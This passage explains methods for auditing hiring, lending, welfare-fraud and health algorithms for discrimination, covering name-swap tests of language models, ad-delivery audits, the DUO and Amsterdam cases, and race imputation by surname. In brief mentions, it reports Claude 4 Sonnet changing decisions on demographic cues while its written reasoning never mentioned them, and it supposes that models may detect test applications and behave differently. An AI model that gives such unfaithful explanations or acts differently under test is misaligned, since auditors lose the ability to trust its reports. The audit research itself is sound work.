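An and three co-authors had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They report in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more than equally qualified white men, and Black men 0.30 points less. Even these small differences can affect who advances, because many candidates score close to any cut-off. With a pass mark of 80, a Black man's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points, and a Black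 woman's would rise by 1.7.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models, including GPT-3.5, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model estimated more for the male versions on average, by 1% to 2.8%. The four studies' results for GPT-3.5 do not agree:

| Study | Task | Men and women | Black and white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
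| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications | Women ahead | Black candidates ahead |
| VoxDev | Score invented résumés | Women ahead | Black women ahead of white women; Black men behind white men |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone interview | Men ahead | White candidates ahead |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men ahead | Less consistent across the five models than the gender gap |

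The researchers may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues used a version labelled 0125, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. The jobs, résumés and instructions also differed, so nobody can tell from the published results which difference mattered. An employer who read that "GPT-3.5" had passed an audit would learn very little about their own tool.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied the form of the question while keeping the applications fixed. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, attached 40 names to each profile, and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each profile on its own, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked it in a group of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant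 after correction. Black names did get ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the rankings to test how small a difference their analysis could detect. It reliably recovered large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute. They also found that candidates gained about a tenth of a place by appearing first on the list. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though they could not establish from the data which effect was really larger.

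They also nearly made a familiar mistake. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of hiring cases, Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points. But the subset had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications. An auditor who takes a convenient sample from a balanced experiment can lose the balance that justified the causal claim.

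The prompts in that study were short and gave little context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that context can matter a great deal. The models tested showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture opened gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

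Comparing paired decisions revealed bias that the models' explanations did not. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the demographic signal. The model never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning, and each explanation, read alone, gave a plausible case for or against the candidate.

Most of these studies report the net gap between groups, which can hide a large number of changed decisions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging the candidate's fit sometimes changed sharply, without consistently favouring any group. Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that such shifts could affect many decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta,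 favoured Black names by a net 3.0 points, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Some of those differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. Nghiem and colleagues ran every request twice to measure that noise, and an auditor should do the same before attributing a difference to the name.

### Who gets to see a job advert

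People can also lose a chance at a job because a platform never shows them the advert. An auditor can't easily invent thousands of convincing Facebook users, but she can buy adverts and look at the platform's figures on who saw them. The advert is the input to this test, and the make-up of the audience is the output.

A job advert may reach more men than women because the advertiser targeted men or because more men have the required qualifications. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of adverts for similar jobs with similar requirements, at companies whose existing workforces had different shares of men and women. For example, two companies may both require delivery drivers to have a driving licence, but one employs mostly men as drivers and the other mostly women. If the platform shows the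 first company's advert to more men than the second's, differences in qualifications can't easily explain it. They found this kind of skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a later audit of a public employment agency, cites the work as evidence that a platform's optimisation can reproduce gender disparities whatever targeting the advertiser chooses.

The campaign group Global Witness ran simpler tests in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mainly to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Global Witness published the results in 2023, and women's rights organisations in the Netherlands and France used them in complaints to their national equality bodies.

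The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the Dutch case on 18 February 2025. It found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes the finding as indirect discrimination. The complainants didn't have to show how the algorithm worked. The Institute in effect accepted the skewed audiences as enough to require an answer from Meta, which failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate.

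In a ruling of 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des Droits also found indirect sex discrimination. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the complaint drew on the same 2023 findings. The regulator gave Meta three months to say how it would make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to LexisNexis.

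Global Witness's evidence would not meet Imana and colleagues' standard, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications. But European law treats an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages one sex as indirect discrimination unless the organisation can justify it, so the complainants didn't have to rule out every innocent explanation first. Their tests also had an advantage over most tests of language models, because they ran on the deployed system and measured what it showed real users.

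### What a name stands for

A distinctive name can suggest a family's income and education as well as race. Kline and colleagues tested whether employers responded differently to different names within the same race and sex, and found no significant evidence that they did. This makes class a less likely explanation for the racial gap, though a non-significant result can't rule it out.

Adding more signals makes the applicant's identity clearer but the result harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, and added words such as "decisive" to male versions and "empathetic" to female versions. When they tested the two kinds of signal separately on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. The full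 gap is therefore unlikely to appear for an employer whose applicants' résumés don't pair gender with such words.

The auditor should also check that the system recognises the identity each application is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check on four models, which nearly always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but identified the white ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing "Black" with "white" candidates was therefore closer to comparing Black candidates with candidates of no stated race.

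Signalling race through names, dialect or explicit labels can also lead to different conclusions about bias in the same model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and recorded how each signal changed the answers. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of signal was used for both, but the correlation between different kinds of signal for the same race was only 0.66. A tool that ignores names could therefore still respond to the way an applicant writes.

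### People who could not exist, and people a test cannot build

Holding everything else equal can produce odd applicants. Kline and colleagues gave everyone two or three previous jobs, whether the graduation date implied an age of 22 or 58. Employers contacted applicants over 40 slightly less often, by 0.6 percentage points. Part of that gap may be a reaction to older applicants' very short work histories rather than to their age. But giving older applicants longer careers would have varied experience along with age. Language models may also detect that artificial applications are a test and respond differently.

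Tests with matched résumés also miss much of what disadvantages real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. It would pass any name-swap test, yet it could still penalise a group through work history, dialect or anything else that correlates with race or sex. When they removed the obvious clues from their real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. Passing a name-swap test is therefore weak assurance that a tool doesn't disadvantage women by penalising employment gaps, if such gaps are more common among women.

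Some tools take inputs that an auditor can't readily fabricate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes the hiring platform pymetrics, which bases its recommendations on how applicants play assessment games. A record of someone's clicks and reaction times contains no name to swap, and an auditor would need to know how play differs between groups to invent a realistic player. Kline and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when employers required personality tests. They filled in answers that would let every applicant pass, so their experiment could not detect bias in those tests.

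### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even perfectly matched applications can give a misleading estimate of discrimination. Suppose employers call an applicant whenever her apparent quality is above zero. That quality is the sum of x, which comes from the résumé, and the employer's guess about what the résumé omits. The guesses follow a bell curve and average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation, σ, is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The callback rate is then Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

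| Résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, x = −1 | 16% | 25% |
| Strong, x = 1 | 84% | 75% |

Even if employers apply the same bar to everyone and think equally well of both groups on average, a tester can report a bias towards group B when the résumés are weak and towards group A when they are strong.

David Neumark addresses this problem in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* by varying the applicants' qualifications. In the example, moving from the weak résumé to the strong one shifts x/σ by 2 for group A but by only 1.33 for group B. The ratio of these shifts, 1.5, equals the ratio of group B's standard deviation to group A's. The tester can use this ratio to correct for the difference in spread, and here the corrected gap is zero. The correction assumes that employers value the better qualification equally in both groups. If they discount a degree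 when a Black applicant holds it, group B's callback rate will also respond less to the stronger résumé, and the tester may mistake discrimination for a difference in spread.

The objection is weaker when the question is whether an employer treated people differently by race. An employer that uses a name to guess at hidden ability is still using race, and Kline and colleagues expect courts to regard productivity arguments for doing so as a pretext. The objection is also weaker for software, because if a program consistently scores the same résumé differently under two names, the name caused the difference, regardless of the spreads.

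The direction of a tool's bias may depend on how good the résumés are, so an auditor who tests only average candidates could miss a penalty that falls on the best. She also needs both weak and strong applications to check that the tool can tell a good supervisor from a bad one, because a tool that gave every applicant a score of 0.5 would pass any name-swap test.

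## Studies of decisions already made about real people

An auditor who has an employer's records doesn't need to invent applicants. The records cover the people who applied and the cut-off the employer used, and they may also show how recruiters used the scores. For example, they might show that a recruiter overruled the tool's recommendation to interview someone, which an auditor couldn't learn by querying the tool.

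Studies of real decisions lack the random assignment of a correspondence test, so differences between the applicants could explain a gap in interviews. Statisticians call this confounding. A factor related to both group membership and the decision can create a gap that looks like an effect of group membership, or hide a real effect. Auditors control for such factors by comparing people for whom they are the same. Disputes about these studies are often about which factors to control for.

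### A health score that predicted spending

Care-management programmes in US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools.

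The researchers worked with an academic hospital that used the tool, and studied 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year they had the score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, the patient's later costs, and health records with diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

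The tool was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, so two patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Race was not one of the tool's inputs, so a tester could not have changed a patient's race to see whether the score changed. The explanation was that the developers had trained the tool to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number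 of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a tool that predicted spending accurately would, on average, score Black patients below equally sick white patients.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the health that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the second figure is not a forecast of what a better tool would do. The researchers also trained three new models that differed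 only in what they predicted, and the share of Black patients changed less between them. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
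| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An auditor who tested accuracy on the tool's own target would prefer the first model, which is best at finding the most expensive patients but selects the fewest Black patients. The industry also tested such tools this way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it measured how well they predicted costs. Checking accuracy separately by race would not have helped, since the cost predictions were about right for both groups. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the tool as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and want auditors to establish who chose the target and what the alternatives were.

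Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs is reasonable if the aim is partly to save money, but they argue that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, which makes health the better target. An auditor has to find out what the programme is for, which the scores can't show, and then check the scores against a measure closer to that purpose. Even a count of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because patients who see doctors less often may have illnesses that nobody has recorded.

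The records also showed that doctors' review of the scores, which was part of the deployed system, corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

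The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the difference fell to 7,758.

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Unlike the hospital, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, had no record of race for the people it investigated, who were students suspected of fraud. DUO pays students who live away from their parents about €200 a month more, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple rule to estimate who might be claiming the higher grant improperly. The rule gave each student a score from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents. Staff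 worked through the students in order of score and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. That figure could not show how DUO chose whom to check, because it covered only students whom DUO had accused and who had found a lawyer. The education minister stopped use of the rule and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and DUO hired the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

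Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) explains how the auditors obtained data on origin. DUO supplied its records to Statistics Netherlands, which knows where students and their parents were born. Statistics Netherlands returned counts by origin for 1,401 groups of students, such as those in the highest risk category or those who had received a home visit. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for very small groups, so the auditors could measure disparities without learning any individual's origin. Without these counts, they would have had to estimate origin from proxies such as postcodes.

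The figures for 2014 compare students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, with students of Dutch origin:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood compared with Dutch-origin students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
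| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

These figures cover every grant recipient on one date in 2014, so they contain no sampling error. The rule produced a disparity because two of its three criteria were closely related to origin. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. Students with a non-European background were also more likely to live near their parents. Age worked slightly in their favour because they tended to be older.

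Most of the disparity arose after the rule had rated the students' risk. Among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to be picked by staff. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and noted that the working instructions could have contributed to the disparity. For example, the instructions exempted student houses from visits, and staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives.

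In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to get a high-risk rating, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check. The rule put students whose parents' address was missing in a separate "unknown" category, which included many migrants born outside Europe. An auditor who compared only high-risk ratings would have concluded that the rule slightly favoured students with a non-European background, and would have missed that DUO selected them for checks far more often.

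DUO might have cited the results to defend its choices. The 2014 counts imply that home visits found misuse in about 60% of cases involving students with a non-European background and about 17% of all others. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking. But extra checks increase the number of cases found, not the share of visits that find misuse, so they don't explain the difference between 60% and 17%.

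That difference doesn't establish that one group misused the grant more. Staff chose whom to visit, so the students visited may not resemble the rest of their group. The auditors could not examine whether the visits were biased, and DUO's random samples were too small to measure misuse by origin. Some findings of misuse were also wrong. Students won one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Algorithm Audit concluded that nobody could determine from the available data whether misuse rates differed.

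The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, when it published PwC's report, more than two months before the auditors received the linked data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government later announced €61 million in compensation. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors and had breached EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance. DUO switched to random checks. A Dutch state commission has since recommended that public bodies stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

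### Amsterdam's welfare model before and during its pilot

Some European welfare agencies never looked for such disparities. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of data to identify welfare applications for further investigation.

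The city found bias in early tests and revised the model. Before the pilot, it stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. The comparison was with the city's own staff, so the model could do better than they did and still treat groups unequally. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident enough to hand over its code and documents as soon as a reporter asked.

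From April to August 2023, the city tried the model on real applications. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Journalists who investigated the project were more critical. An MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that the city found the system "still not fair and effective". According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city scrapped it because biases remained in the pilot, including one against women.

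The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because a pilot can show a gap between men and women without providing enough data to establish that the gap would persist. The city stopped anyway, in effect requiring proof that the model was not biased.

A model's results in live use can differ from those in development. Fraud models usually learn from past investigations, which cover only the people staff chose to investigate, and the applicants may have changed since then. If developers try to remove bias by repeatedly adjusting a model until the gaps in one dataset shrink, they also partly fit it to chance patterns that won't recur among new applicants. An auditor should therefore treat a bias test on development data as a forecast, and check it against decisions about people whose records weren't used to revise the model.

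### What to hold constant

A disparity in complete records establishes that a process gave one group fewer benefits or more burdens. It doesn't establish why. Controls can help explain it, but the same calculation can clear an employer or hide what the employer did. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a company, and the auditor divides them into two categories:

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
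|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Category 2 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All applicants | 88 of 200 (44%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

The overall impact ratio is 0.59, but the gap disappears within each category. If the categories are driving and office jobs, and applicants chose freely between them, the equal rates are a good reason to think that the company treated men and women alike. If the company's advertising steered women away from the driving jobs, controlling for the job hides the effect of the advertising. If category 1 means "high score from the hiring tool", the auditor has controlled for the output of the tool she was supposed to audit, and the equal rates show only that recruiters followed it. The numbers are the same in all three cases, so she has to know how people ended up in each category.

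The comparison of DUO students with the same risk rating raises this problem. It helps show how much staff added to the disparity, but it leaves out the disparity in the ratings, as Algorithm Audit warns. An auditor who controlled for education, age and distance from parents would find no disparity in the rule's scores, because students who match on all three get the same score. The same happens when an auditor controls for every input to any fixed rule that doesn't use the protected attribute, however much harm the rule does. A vendor's finding of "no disparity after controlling for all the factors the model considers" is therefore almost no evidence that the model is harmless.

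Leaving out a control can also hide harm. Black patients made up 11.9% of Obermeyer and colleagues' sample but 17.7% of those the tool automatically identified for extra help. White patients were therefore selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, which would have suggested a disadvantage for white patients under the four-fifths rule. Black and white patients with equal scores had almost the same later costs. Only a comparison of their health shows that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. All three analyses use the same decisions, but the comparison of health is the relevant one if the programme exists to help people who are ill.

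An auditor therefore needs to justify each control on grounds that don't depend on the result. A factor is a good candidate if it bears on the purpose of the decision and the process under audit didn't create it. The organisation's choice to use a factor isn't enough to justify controlling for it. Under EU law, as Holstege and colleagues summarise it, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They cite a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women, differently. The EU's highest court found indirect discrimination. An auditor who controlled for part-time status, comparing part-time women only with part-time men, would have missed this discrimination.

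Even with well-chosen controls, some relevant factors will be missing from the records. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus point out that many causal explanations can fit the same data, and recommend working out how much unobserved factors could change a conclusion. In a simple case, a hidden yes-or-no factor can account for all of a 5.5-fold difference in selection only if it is at least 5.5 times as common in one group as in the other and makes selection at least 5.5 times as likely.

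If staff had otherwise picked evenly among the students rated high risk, at least 82% of the Dutch-origin students in that category would have had to live in student houses for DUO's exemption for such houses to produce the 5.5-fold gap alone. That is hard to believe, because the rule filled the category largely with vocational students and people living near their parents.

Differences in risk within the category don't explain the gap either. The category combined "very high" and "high" ratings, and students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the "very high" group and 31.2% of the "high" group. If staff had picked at random from the "very high" group alone, about 43.5% of the students they chose would have had a non-European background, but the actual figure was 73.9%. Some combination of instructions and circumstances might still explain the rest of the gap, but DUO would have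 to identify it.

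## Estimating disparities when group or outcome data are missing

Algorithm Audit could measure the disparities in DUO's fraud checks only because Statistics Netherlands had data on the students' origins. Most auditors have no partner with such data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders must record the race of mortgage applicants but generally may not ask applicants for other credit, such as car loans, about their race. This restriction is meant to keep race out of lending decisions, but it also leaves regulators without the data they need to check whether race affects those decisions.

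Outcome data can also be missing. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When either group or outcome data are missing, the auditor has to use outside data, make assumptions or report a range of possible answers.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

In the US, the usual substitute for missing race data is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers developed. It uses surname and place of residence as proxies (recorded variables that stand in for a missing one) to estimate the probability that each person belongs to each racial group.

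By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r, s). Census tables supply the first factor, the group's share of people with that surname. The second is the chance that a member of the group with that surname lives in the area, which no census table shows. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of the whole group that lives there:

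P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose 40% of the people who share a car-loan applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 2 of every 100,000 white people. Multiplying the surname shares by these rates gives 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2, so the probability that she is Black is 4.0/5.2, or 77%. An analyst gets the same answer by starting from the neighbourhood and updating on the surname, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) does for voters in Los Angeles.

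The replacement is valid only if, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is never quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The most probable group was correct for 81% of them, but the method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white. *STRATA* (2025) cites earlier work showing that BISG often misclassifies members of minorities as white when they live in affluent areas, and those are the people most likely to get a loan.

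### Why the guesses distort the gap

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, used BISG to support a $98 million case against the car lender Ally Bank. Critics objected that the method appeared to exaggerate racial gaps. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out why it might. This is one of their invented examples, with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each:

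| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 73 of 100 |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 27 of 100 |
| **Both** | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is 10 percentage points in favour of group A. The auditor sees only the last column and the make-up of each neighbourhood. If she labels every applicant as a member of the local majority, she counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B, and reports a gap of 73 − 27 = 46 percentage points.

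Her labelling errors are correlated with approval. The members of group B whom she mislabels live in the richer neighbourhood, where the lender approves most people, so she counts many of group B's approvals as group A's. If the lender approved everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the true gap would be 40 percentage points, but her estimate would be 100.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting applicants instead of labelling them. Each applicant in the richer neighbourhood counts as 70% of a member of group A and 30% of a member of group B. In the starker example, this gives a gap of exactly 40 points. In the table, it gives approval rates of 59.2% and 40.8%. That gap of 18.4 points is more accurate than the 46 points from labelling, but still nearly double the true gap.

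The weighted estimate has only one source of error, which is unequal treatment of people with the same proxies. For each group, the error is

−(average covariance between membership and approval within a neighbourhood) / (group's share of applicants).

In the table, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, so the covariance for group A is −0.021 in both. Dividing this by a share of one half and changing the sign gives 4.2 points, which is exactly how much the method overestimates group A's rate. If the lender had favoured group A over its neighbours, the weighted gap would have been too small. The method therefore understates discrimination between otherwise similar neighbours, probably the kind a fair-lending auditor most wants to find.

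Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications with recorded race, using only location as the proxy. Labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Analysts sometimes try to avoid mistakes by labelling only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a high threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unlabelled.

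An auditor also can't correct the estimate by assuming that the error always runs in one direction. Xin and colleagues matched each North Carolina voter to the average car-insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters faced quotes $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Using guessed race raised that gap to $3.42 but lowered the Hispanic–white gap from $3.55 to $3.32. Mixing up the groups would by itself have cut the Black–white gap to $1.71, but the labelling errors also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the postcode, which more than offset that reduction.

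### Using the surname as an experiment

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan et al., 2023) presents a correction called BIRDiE, which compares people in the same area whose surnames differ in racial make-up. Suppose 90% of local people with one surname are Black and 10% are white, while 20% of those with another surname are Black and 80% are white. A lender approves 46% of applicants with the first surname and 60% of those with the second. If the surname itself does not affect approval, the 70-point difference in racial make-up accounts for the 14-point difference in approvals. The approval rate is therefore 14/0.7, or 20 points, lower for Black applicants than for white applicants.

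The full method substantially outperformed existing ones on North Carolina voter records, where the true answer was known. McCartan and colleagues then applied it to US tax data and found that Black and Hispanic filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction much less often than white and Asian filers.

The estimate depends on the surname being unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area. This is plausible for tax deductions but doubtful in hiring, because a recruiter who reacts to distinctively Black names may treat two Black applicants differently because of their names.

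Surname changes at marriage can also bias these estimates. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike 2026) examined voter files from six southern US states that record race. The version of BISG with first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. About 13% of the Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race, and these women differed politically from other Asian women. As a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party preference between Asian men and women. Omitting married names or replacing them with maiden names removed much of the bias. A similar bias is likely in loan audits that report separate figures for Asian women, because marriage can affect household income as well as surname.

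### What can be known without further assumptions

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, ask instead which gaps are compatible with the data. In an area with N applicants, of whom M belong to a group and K get a loan, the number of group members with loans must lie between

max(0, K + M − N) and min(K, M).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which can be found by counting. In the richer neighbourhood of the table, the lender refused 27 people. Group B has 30 members there, so at least three of them got loans, and all 30 could have. In the poorer neighbourhood, between zero and 27 members of group B got loans. Across both, group B got between 3 and 57 of the 100 loans, and group A got the rest. The gap therefore lies between 14 points in favour of group B and 94 points in favour of group A.

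Adding more applicants in the same proportions would not narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap has a single possible value only if, for nearly everyone, the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, which a surname and an address rarely do. The starker example had an exact answer because location determined every decision. An auditor of a fixed scoring rule could also calculate the gap exactly if she knew all the rule's inputs and had an outside dataset showing how race varies with them.

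The researchers computed the bounds for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and included zero. Adding the mild assumption that the relationship between race and approval changes smoothly with income helped only slightly. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the ranges narrow.

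Even a range as wide as −14 to 94 is useful to a regulator, because it shows that the 18-point estimate comes mostly from an assumption about how the lender treats neighbours.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Machine-learning researchers call recorded outcomes "labels", and labels are "selective" when true outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge jails a defendant for fear that he would miss his trial, the records can't show whether the defendant would have appeared if released.

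Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank approves 600, and 60 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 10%. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all applicants is 60/1,000, or 6%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it is 460/1,000, or 46%. The bank's records are compatible with any rate from 6% to 46%.

That range is 40 points wide because the bank refused 40% of applicants. If it refuses 20% of one group and 60% of another, the ranges are 20 and 60 points wide, so the auditor knows less about the group the bank refuses more often.

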